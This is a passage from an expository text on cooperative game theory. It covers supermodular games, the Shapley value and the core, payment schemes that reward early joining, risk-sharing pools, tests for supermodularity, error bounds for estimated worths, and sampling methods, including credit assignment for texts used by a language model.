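Player 1's final marginal contribution stays at 3, but the sum of all players' contributions grows faster than the total to divide. The τ-value therefore gives player 1 a smaller fraction of that contribution.

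The τ-value is in the core of this game and of all its subgames, so choosing a core division at every stage is not enough to protect existing members. Player 1 would find it hard to keep player 4 out, because player 4's joining raises what players 2 and 3 each receive from about 1.14 to about 1.64. Andreescu and Šunić conclude that the full group may still form, but that a dissatisfied member might work to undermine it.

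The Shapley value avoids the problem by using consistent lotteries over orders for groups of every size. The same approach works for every other core division of a supermodular game, because each comes from some lottery over orders. If each smaller group uses that lottery with the absent players crossed out, no player's payment falls as the group grows. Every core division is therefore the final division of some population-monotonic scheme, even if the rule that selected it does not encourage the grand coalition.

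### Paying people when they arrive

In a supermodular game, players who received their marginal contributions on arrival would have a reason to delay joining. In the running example, player 3 receives 0 by joining first, 18 after player 1 alone, 30 after player 2 alone, and 48 by joining last.

*Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* analyses this incentive with a model of entry. At each stage, a randomly chosen outsider can enter immediately or pass. If that player passes, another randomly chosen outsider enters first. A player who passes may get another offer later. The last outsider has to enter, so everyone eventually joins and players choose only when to do so.

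A payment plan is "fully voluntary" if entering immediately is a best choice for every player at every stage, assuming the others enter as soon as chance picks them. Marginal payments fail this test in the running example. The table shows what player 3 can expect when picked.

| Already in the group | Enter now | Pass once, then accept the next offer | Pass every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 36 | 48 |
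| Player 1 | 18 | 48 | 48 |
| Player 2 | 30 | 48 | 48 |

In a supermodular game, marginal payments are fully voluntary only if the game is additive. A player who joins now receives their marginal contribution to the current group. If they pass, they will join a larger group later, where they contribute, and so receive, at least as much. If the game is not additive, some player contributes strictly more to some larger group than to a smaller one. That player does better to pass when offered a place in the smaller group, because the larger group has a positive chance of forming before the next offer.

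Supermodularity puts the Shapley value in the core, but it also makes joining early unwise when players are paid their marginal contributions, because a player adds more to a larger group. Every player would like to join last, but only one can. In a submodular game, players add the most when they join early, so marginal payments are fully voluntary.

### Keeping an account for each member

The group can remove the incentive to wait and still pay everyone their Shapley value. For every coalition S, it divides v(S) into accounts for the members, with each player's account in the full group equal to their Shapley value. Whenever someone joins, the group pays each member the change in their account. These payments add up to the player's final balance, so a player receives the same total whenever they join and gains nothing by waiting.

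The Shapley values of the subgames can serve as the accounts. In the order 1, 2, 3, they give the following payments.

| Newcomer | Gain to divide | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Player 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 | – |
| Player 3 | 48 | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 60 | 15 | 21 | 24 |

Marginal payments would have given the players 0, 12 and 48 in this order. Because the game is supermodular, the accounts never fall, so no existing member has to return money.

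Accounts can produce any division of v(N) in any game, but members may have to pay money back. In the glove market, players 1 and 2 hold 1 between them before player 3 arrives, but their final Shapley payments total only 5/6. At least one of them must therefore give up money to player 3, whose arrival adds no value. Accounts can avoid such repayments only if they form a population-monotonic scheme.

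Accounts leave players indifferent about when they join, so even a small private benefit from waiting could lead them to delay. The model also omits discounting and the option to leave permanently.

If a group also wants to stay as close as possible to marginal payments, *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* selects the fully voluntary plan with the smallest sum of squared changes to those payments, while keeping the Shapley value as the average outcome. Suppose three players make nothing alone, each pair makes 15, and all three make 30. Marginal payments give 0 to the first player to join and 15 to each of the others. In the closest voluntary plan, the second player keeps 9 and gives 6 to the first, and the third keeps 7 and gives 4 to each of the others. In total, the first, second and third players receive 10, 13 and 7. A player offered first place can expect 10 whether accepting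 or declining, and a player offered second place does better by accepting.

Suppose instead that the newcomer keeps part of each gain and the existing members split the rest equally, with no final division fixed in advance. A productive coalition can then receive less than its worth. This happens in the earlier game where players 1 and 2 make 1 together and player 3 adds nothing. Among voluntary plans of this kind, the one closest to marginal payments produces the division seen earlier, which leaves the pair with 11/12. When player 1 or 2 joins last, that player keeps about 0.36, and the two existing members, including player 3, receive about 0.32 each. Player 3 has to pay in some of the other orders but still receives 1/12 on average. Accounts based on the subgames' Shapley values would always leave player 3 with 0.

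### When nobody knows who will join next

A start-up has to pay its founders before it knows who else will join. Ge, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games*, consider payment rules that use only the worths of coalitions of people who have already arrived. They look for rules that meet three requirements:

- Staying: nobody's share falls when others arrive.
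- Early arrival: nobody gains by arriving later while the others keep their order.
- Shapley-fairness: each player's average share over all orders equals their Shapley value.

If a game is supermodular and no coalition has negative worth, giving each member their Shapley value in the group so far meets all three. Shares never fall as the group grows, and the final shares do not depend on the order of arrival.

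No rule can meet the three requirements in the glove market, where player 1 needs either player 2 or player 3 to produce a value of 1. Suppose some rule did. If only players 1 and 2 ever arrive, Shapley-fairness requires player 1's shares in the orders (1, 2) and (2, 1) to sum to 1. If player 3 then arrives, there is nothing more to divide, and the staying requirement fixes the existing shares. Player 1's shares in the orders (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) therefore also sum to 1, and by the same argument so do those in (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2).

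Player 1's Shapley value is 2/3, so player 1's shares in the six orders must sum to 4. Player 1 must therefore receive the whole 1 in both of the remaining orders, 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1. The early-arrival requirement means that player 1 cannot receive less after moving forward from 2, 3, 1 to 2, 1, 3 or 1, 2, 3. Player 1's shares in those two orders then sum to 2, which contradicts the earlier total of 1.

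Aziz, Guo and Sun (2025), in *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games*, drop the Shapley-fairness requirement. For games in which a newcomer never lowers the group's worth, they construct rules that meet the other two requirements and immediately pay every newcomer who adds value. Earlier members whose departure would lower the current worth also receive part of each new gain. These rules use the worths of about n² coalitions, whereas calculating the Shapley value exactly can require exponentially many.

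The three requirements are easier to meet when the group is sharing costs. Staying then means that no one's charge rises as the group grows. If costs are submodular, charging each member their Shapley value in the group so far meets all three requirements. *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing* (2024) constructs a rule that meets them for every cost function in which adding a user never lowers the total cost.

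### Admitting new members to a risk-sharing pool

Insurers, firms and countries that share risks often admit new members. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* defines the worth of a pool as the amount by which sharing lowers its members' total cost of risk. If the members are risk-averse, every pool can divide this amount in a way that lies in the core. But the paper finds that these games are rarely supermodular, so a newcomer can reduce an existing member's Shapley payment.

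In one example, rescaled here, each member measures the cost of a risk by the average loss in the worst half of outcomes. The losses depend on two fair coin tosses. Members 1 and 2 each lose 12 if both coins land heads, and member 3 loses 12 if the coins differ. Members 1 and 3 save 6 by pooling their risks, as do members 2 and 3. All three together also save 6, but members 1 and 2 save nothing without member 3.

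This is the glove market with every worth multiplied by six and member 3 owning the left glove. Under the Shapley value, member 1 receives 3 in a pool with member 3, but only 1 after member 2 joins as a possible replacement. The only core division for all three members gives the whole saving to member 3, so a population-monotonic scheme would have to give member 1 nothing in the smaller pools as well.

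The paper examines two other rules a pool could write into its founding contract without knowing who might join later. The proportional rule divides the pool's cost of risk using fixed weights, such as the members' expected losses. Under this rule, existing members never lose as the pool grows if and only if the cost per unit of weight never rises. The pricing rule charges each member more for losses that occur when the pool as a whole is doing badly.

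Neither rule always protects existing members. In another rescaled example from the paper, members 1, 2 and 3 face independent losses of 12, 24 and 24, each with probability 1/2. The table shows how much member 1 gains from belonging to the pool.

| Rule | Pool of members 1 and 2 | After member 3 enters |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to expected loss | 2 | 3 |
| Pricing | 6 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 |

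Member 1 has a cost of 12 alone. Under the proportional rule, member 1 pays 10 in the two-member pool (a third of the total cost of 30) and then 9 in the larger pool (a fifth of the total cost of 45).

Under the pricing rule, the charge is member 1's average loss in the worst half of outcomes for the pool. In the smaller pool, these are the outcomes in which member 2 has a loss. Member 1 has a loss in half of them, so the charge is 6. In the larger pool, member 1 has a loss in three quarters of the worst outcomes, so the charge rises to 9.

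This game is not supermodular, because member 1 adds 6 to the savings when joining member 2 alone but only 3 when joining both other members. Even so, nobody's Shapley payment falls when a new member enters.

The pricing rule does protect existing members in some pools where all the losses rise and fall together, which makes diversification impossible. Such a pool can still benefit from admitting a reinsurer who will bear the risk more cheaply. The paper proves that, for the risk measures most common in practice, no existing member loses under the pricing rule when such a reinsurer joins.

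## How can the condition be checked, and what if the worths are only estimates?

We can rely on the guarantees for supermodular games only if we know that the game is supermodular. If every worth is known exactly, a finite test determines whether it is. A large game has too many worths to list, and often only estimates are available.

### The local test

A game is supermodular if and only if, for every pair of players i and j and every coalition S without them,

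v(S∪i∪j) − v(S∪j) ≥ v(S∪i) − v(S).

A game is supermodular if, for every two players i and j and every coalition S containing neither, i adds at least as much to S with j as to S alone. These comparisons are enough, as shown in the proof of Ichiishi's theorem. Swapping i and j gives the same inequality, so there is one for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs of players and each of the 2^(n−2) coalitions without them, or n(n−1)·2^(n−3) in total. The original definition compares any two coalitions S and T, and the last column of the table counts the pairs of coalitions in which neither contains the other.

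| Players | Worths | Local inequalities | Pairs of coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 11,520 | 465,751 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 49,807,360 | about 546 billion |

The list of local inequalities cannot be shortened, because none of them follows from the others. *The cone of supermodular games on finite distributive lattices* (2018) credits this result to Kuipers and colleagues. In the earlier game where players 1 and 2 lose 3 by working together without player 3, only one of the six inequalities fails, but the Shapley value is outside the core.

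A weaker condition can be harder to check. Exactness is weaker than supermodularity, but according to computations in *Facets of the Cone of Totally Balanced Games* (2018), testing for it takes 44 inequalities with four players and 280 with five. Testing for supermodularity takes 24 and 80.

Finding the worths may take longer than comparing them. In *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın, 2026), finding each worth means solving an optimization problem. Calculating all the worths took 35 minutes for 18 players, and at that rate would take about 130 days for 30. For large games, it is therefore better to look for a reason why contributions must rise, or for a single case in which they fall.

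### Problems whose structure gives the answer

Suppose an estate is too small to pay all its creditors. Let the worth v(S) of a coalition S be what remains after the other creditors are paid in full, or 0 if nothing remains. Then v(S) is the amount by which the claims of S exceed the estate's shortfall, or 0 if they don't exceed it. A new member's claim first helps to cover the shortfall, and only the rest adds to the coalition's worth. Larger coalitions have already covered more of the shortfall, so the game is supermodular. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues, in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games*, list this bankruptcy game among the standard examples.

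Correlated sources of information also give a supermodular game. Suppose several sensors take related measurements, and each must compress and send its own without access to the others. David Slepian and Jack Wolf showed that a receiver can recover all the measurements only if each coalition S sends at least as much information as its measurements add to those of the other sensors. Madiman takes this minimum as v(S) and the amount each sensor sends as its payoff.

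When sensor i joins S, the worth rises by the information in i's measurement that the sensors still outside S do not provide. As S grows, fewer sensors remain outside, so they reveal less about i's measurement and i adds more worth.

For example, let sensors 1 and 2 each record a fair coin toss, and let sensor 3 record whether the two tosses match. Any two recordings determine the third, so a single sensor could send nothing, but each pair must together send at least 1 bit per round, and all three must send at least 2 bits in total. The Shapley value assigns 2/3 of a bit to each sensor. The sensors can approach this average by compressing many rounds together.

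In other games, the structure makes the condition quicker to check. Kumabe and Maehara (2020), in *Convexity of Hypergraph Matching Game*, consider players who can work only in certain teams. A coalition splits into separate teams to make as much as possible. If single players make nothing, and we ignore any team whose members could make as much by splitting up, the game is supermodular exactly when every two partly overlapping teams could also work as one team that makes at least their combined total minus what their shared members could make without the others.

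For instance, if the teams {1, 2} and {2, 3} each make 1, all three players must be able to make at least 2 as a team. The test compares pairs of teams, so it remains practical with many players if the list of teams is short. It also shows that supermodularity is restrictive here, since no two teams can overlap if all the teams are the same size.

### Pooling budgets for indivisible items

Lee and colleagues study players who pool their budgets to buy items they cannot split. In one example, three players have 2 each, and an item costs 4 and yields 4. One player can buy nothing, two can buy one item, and three can also buy only one. The second player adds 4 and the third adds 0, so the game is not supermodular. Merging groups never lowers their total value, because each group can keep its old plan, but extra money adds nothing until the players can afford another item.

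In the same article, Lee and colleagues measured how often the Shapley value falls outside the core in larger games of this kind. They generated games with 2 to 30 players and 50 items, under two pooling rules. Under full pooling, a coalition could use all of its members' combined allowance of each shared item, and under restricted pooling only half of it. They used a solver to search for the most productive way to split the players into coalitions with non-empty cores, then calculated the Shapley value within each coalition.

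| Size of coalition | Number formed | Shapley value in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 98 |
| 3 to 6 | 31 | 20 |
| 7 to 9 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 146 | 118 |

The Shapley value was in the core for 100 of 102 coalitions under restricted pooling and 18 of 44 under full pooling, which produced larger coalitions. In a two-player game, the Shapley value is in the core whenever the core is non-empty, so the pairs could not have failed. Among coalitions of three or more players, it was in the core in only 20 of 48 cases. The search excluded coalitions with empty cores, so these figures probably understate how often the Shapley value leaves some group with less than its worth.

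Each of the 28 failures shows that the game on that coalition is not supermodular, but the successes do not show that the other games are. The shortfalls were small, at most 0.232% of what the whole coalition made. Some of the cores were very small. In one six-player coalition that made 3,696, even the nucleolus left some group only 0.67 above its worth. The Shapley value differed from the nucleolus by at most about 4 for any player, which was enough to put it outside the core.

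### If the worths are estimates

Let w(S) be an estimate of v(S) with an error of at most ε. Suppose that w(N) = v(N), because the players can see what they have made together. If the estimates are supermodular, the Shapley payments φ_w calculated from them satisfy

φ_w(S) ≥ w(S) ≥ v(S) − ε.

So S receives at least its true worth minus ε, however many players there are. The true game does not have to be supermodular, and S can receive less than its true worth only because of the error in the estimate of that worth. Applying the same bound to the players outside S shows that S receives at most its true final marginal contribution plus ε.

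Estimates of a supermodular game may not be supermodular. Each local inequality involves four worths, so if every estimate is within ε of the true worth, errors can shift the inequality by up to 4ε. The true game is supermodular if every estimated inequality holds by at least 4ε, and it is not if any fails by more than 4ε. In all other cases, the estimates don't determine whether the game is supermodular. *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* (2024) deals with random worths and assumes that the expected worths are supermodular by a fixed margin. With such a margin, accurate enough estimates will also be supermodular.

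If only the true game is supermodular, the errors in different worths can add up. Raising the worth of a coalition T by 1 changes the payment to S by

[ |S∩T| / |T| − |S\T| / |N\T| ] / (the number of coalitions of T's size).

Adding the absolute values of these effects gives the largest possible error, which is less than 2ε for a single player but about 4.7ε for a coalition of 10 players out of 20. If the true game is additive, S should receive exactly its worth, so the amount computed from the estimates can fall short by the whole error.

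In a small game, one can avoid this by using linear programming to find the supermodular game closest to the estimates and using it in their place. The true game is supermodular and within ε of the estimates, so the closest supermodular game is also within ε of them, and therefore within 2ε of the true game. Its Shapley value gives S at most 2ε less than its true worth.

### If contributions sometimes fall

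Now suppose that the worths are exact, but a player's marginal contribution can fall by up to δ as the coalition grows. In any order of joining, each member of S adds at least what they would have added without the outsiders, minus δ. Summing over the members and averaging over all orders gives

φ(S) ≥ v(S) − |S|δ.

For shared costs, S pays at most its stand-alone cost plus |S|δ. In the TVA example with the cost overrun, contributions to cost rise by at most δ = 18.9, so the charge for navigation and power is at most 378.8 + 2 × 18.9 = 416.6. The actual charge is 380.1, so the bound can be far from tight.

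The local test gives another bound. Suppose that none of its inequalities fails by more than γ, and define

w(S) = v(S) − γ|S|(n − |S|)/2.

The amount subtracted depends only on the size of S and is 0 for the full group, so it does not change anyone's Shapley value. It also adds γ to the left side of every local inequality relative to the right, which makes w supermodular. Therefore

φ(S) ≥ v(S) − γ|S|(n − |S|)/2.

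If every pair of players who work together loses γ and there are no other gains or losses, S receives exactly this amount, so no better bound is possible from γ alone.

Small failures can thus add up in a large group. *On Additive Approximate Submodularity* (Chierichetti, Dasgupta and Kumar, 2020) shows that if a function violates the submodular inequalities by at most a fixed amount, its distance from the nearest submodular function grows no faster than n², and in some cases at least as fast as √n. Reversing all the signs gives the same result for supermodular games. The formula for w stays within the n² limit, since it changes no worth by more than γn²/8.

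### Credit for texts used by a language model

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) uses estimated worths to divide credit among the creators whose texts a language model uses to answer a question. The worth of a group of creators is the value the answer would have had if the model had used only their texts. The platform observes the value of the actual answer, which the paper sets to 1, and has to estimate the other worths. In the experiments, a language model answers the question from each selection of texts and then grades the result.

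For supermodular estimates, Harris and colleagues prove that any marginal vector leaves each coalition short by at most ε. The same is true of the Shapley value, by the bound derived above. Computing a marginal vector requires only n worths, but the result depends on an arbitrary order of the creators.

If only the true game is supermodular, they bound the shortfall by twice the sum of the errors along the order. The factor of two is unnecessary, because consecutive members' errors cancel and each estimated worth affects a coalition's total at most once. With 20 creators, the bound without this factor allows a shortfall of up to 19ε, compared with about 4.7ε for a group of 10 under the Shapley value.

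These bounds depend on the largest error, so a low average error is not enough. In a version of an example from the paper, the creators of the first 10 of 20 texts can together produce the whole value of 1, and the other texts add nothing. The estimates also assign a worth of 1 to any coalition that includes all the other 10 creators, which makes them wrong for only about one coalition in 1,000. Each half then appears to be worth 1, but there is only 1 to divide, so any division appears to leave one half short by at least 1/2.

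Harris and colleagues prefer the least core, the set of divisions that minimize the largest shortfall, because the Shapley value can underpay groups of creators. This cannot happen in a supermodular game, but texts often do not form one. For example, if two pages each answer the question, the second adds nothing to the first.

In tests with 32 documents per question, one of the paper's main methods for approximating the least core left 1% of sampled coalitions with a shortfall of more than about 0.64 of the total value on one set of questions and 0.47 on another. If the estimated worths had been within ε of a supermodular game, some division would have kept every shortfall to ε or less. The games in these tests therefore appear to be far from supermodular.

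### Computing the Shapley value by sampling

Even with exact worths, the Shapley value of a large game can take too long to calculate. Averaging the marginal vectors of randomly drawn orders gives an estimate. Liben-Nowell and colleagues analyse this method for supermodular games in which no player lowers a coalition's worth by joining it. They state that 4n(n−1)/r² orders are enough to bring every payment within a fraction r of its true value with probability at least 3/4.

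A player adds the most when joining last, which happens in 1/n of all orders. Contributions are never negative, so the largest is at most nφ_i; otherwise those orders alone would raise the average above φ_i. The variance of a player's contribution in a random order is therefore at most (n−1)φ_i², and Chebyshev's inequality then gives the required number of orders. The authors have since added a note that a step in their original proof was wrong, and that *Addressing The Computational Issues of the Shapley Value* (Maleki, 2015) contains a correct proof of a version of the theorem.

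For an accuracy of 10% with 30 players, the formula gives 348,000 orders, which require about 10 million lookups of worths, far fewer than the 1.07 billion coalitions. With 20 players, it gives 152,000 orders and about 3 million lookups, so listing all 1,048,575 worths would be quicker.

Calculating the Shapley value exactly is impractical in general because a single coalition can affect everyone's payment. Liben-Nowell and colleagues construct supermodular games in which one coalition containing half the players may be worth slightly more than the others of its size. With 20 players there are 184,756 coalitions of that size, and a method can detect the difference only by checking the right one. The effect on payments is tiny, so it does not prevent a good approximation.

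However, if the payments would otherwise be exactly 0, even a tiny change makes the relative error unbounded. The theorem therefore requires that players never lower a coalition's worth. Subtracting its members' individual worths from each coalition's worth makes any supermodular game meet this requirement. Sampling then approximates what each player gains from cooperation.

Exact calculation can be practical when a game has more structure. In supermodular team games, the number of different amounts a player can add is at most proportional to the number of teams. Kumabe and Maehara count how often each amount occurs instead of listing the coalitions.

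Any average of marginal vectors is in the core of a supermodular game, so averaging over a sample of orders still gives payments in the core. Sampling more orders only brings the payments closer to the Shapley value. If the estimated worths are supermodular, any such average leaves a coalition at most ε short of its true worth.

Choosing the orders well can also help. If all the gains come from individuals and pairs, averaging the payments from any order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley value. In the running example, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 give payments of (0, 12, 48) and (30, 30, 0), which average to (15, 21, 24).

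The guarantee depends on using the same orders for every player. Suppose players 1 and 2 make 10 together and gain nothing from anyone else. In any single order, whichever of them arrives second receives the 10. If the sampler draws a separate order for each player, each may arrive before the other in their own order, and both then receive nothing.

Liben-Nowell and colleagues suggest a method for making large errors less likely, but it has a similar problem. It repeats the sampling, takes each player's median payment and rescales the payments to sum to v(N). The rescaled payments may no longer be an average over whole orders. If each median is within 10% of the true value, a coalition is guaranteed only 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of its worth.

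One can check afterwards whether such a division x is in the core by finding the coalition with the largest shortfall, v(S) − x(S). In a supermodular game this shortfall is also a supermodular function of S, so standard algorithms can find its maximum without listing every coalition. *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer, 2025) uses algorithms of this kind to calculate the nucleolus exactly from a number of worths that grows only polynomially with n.
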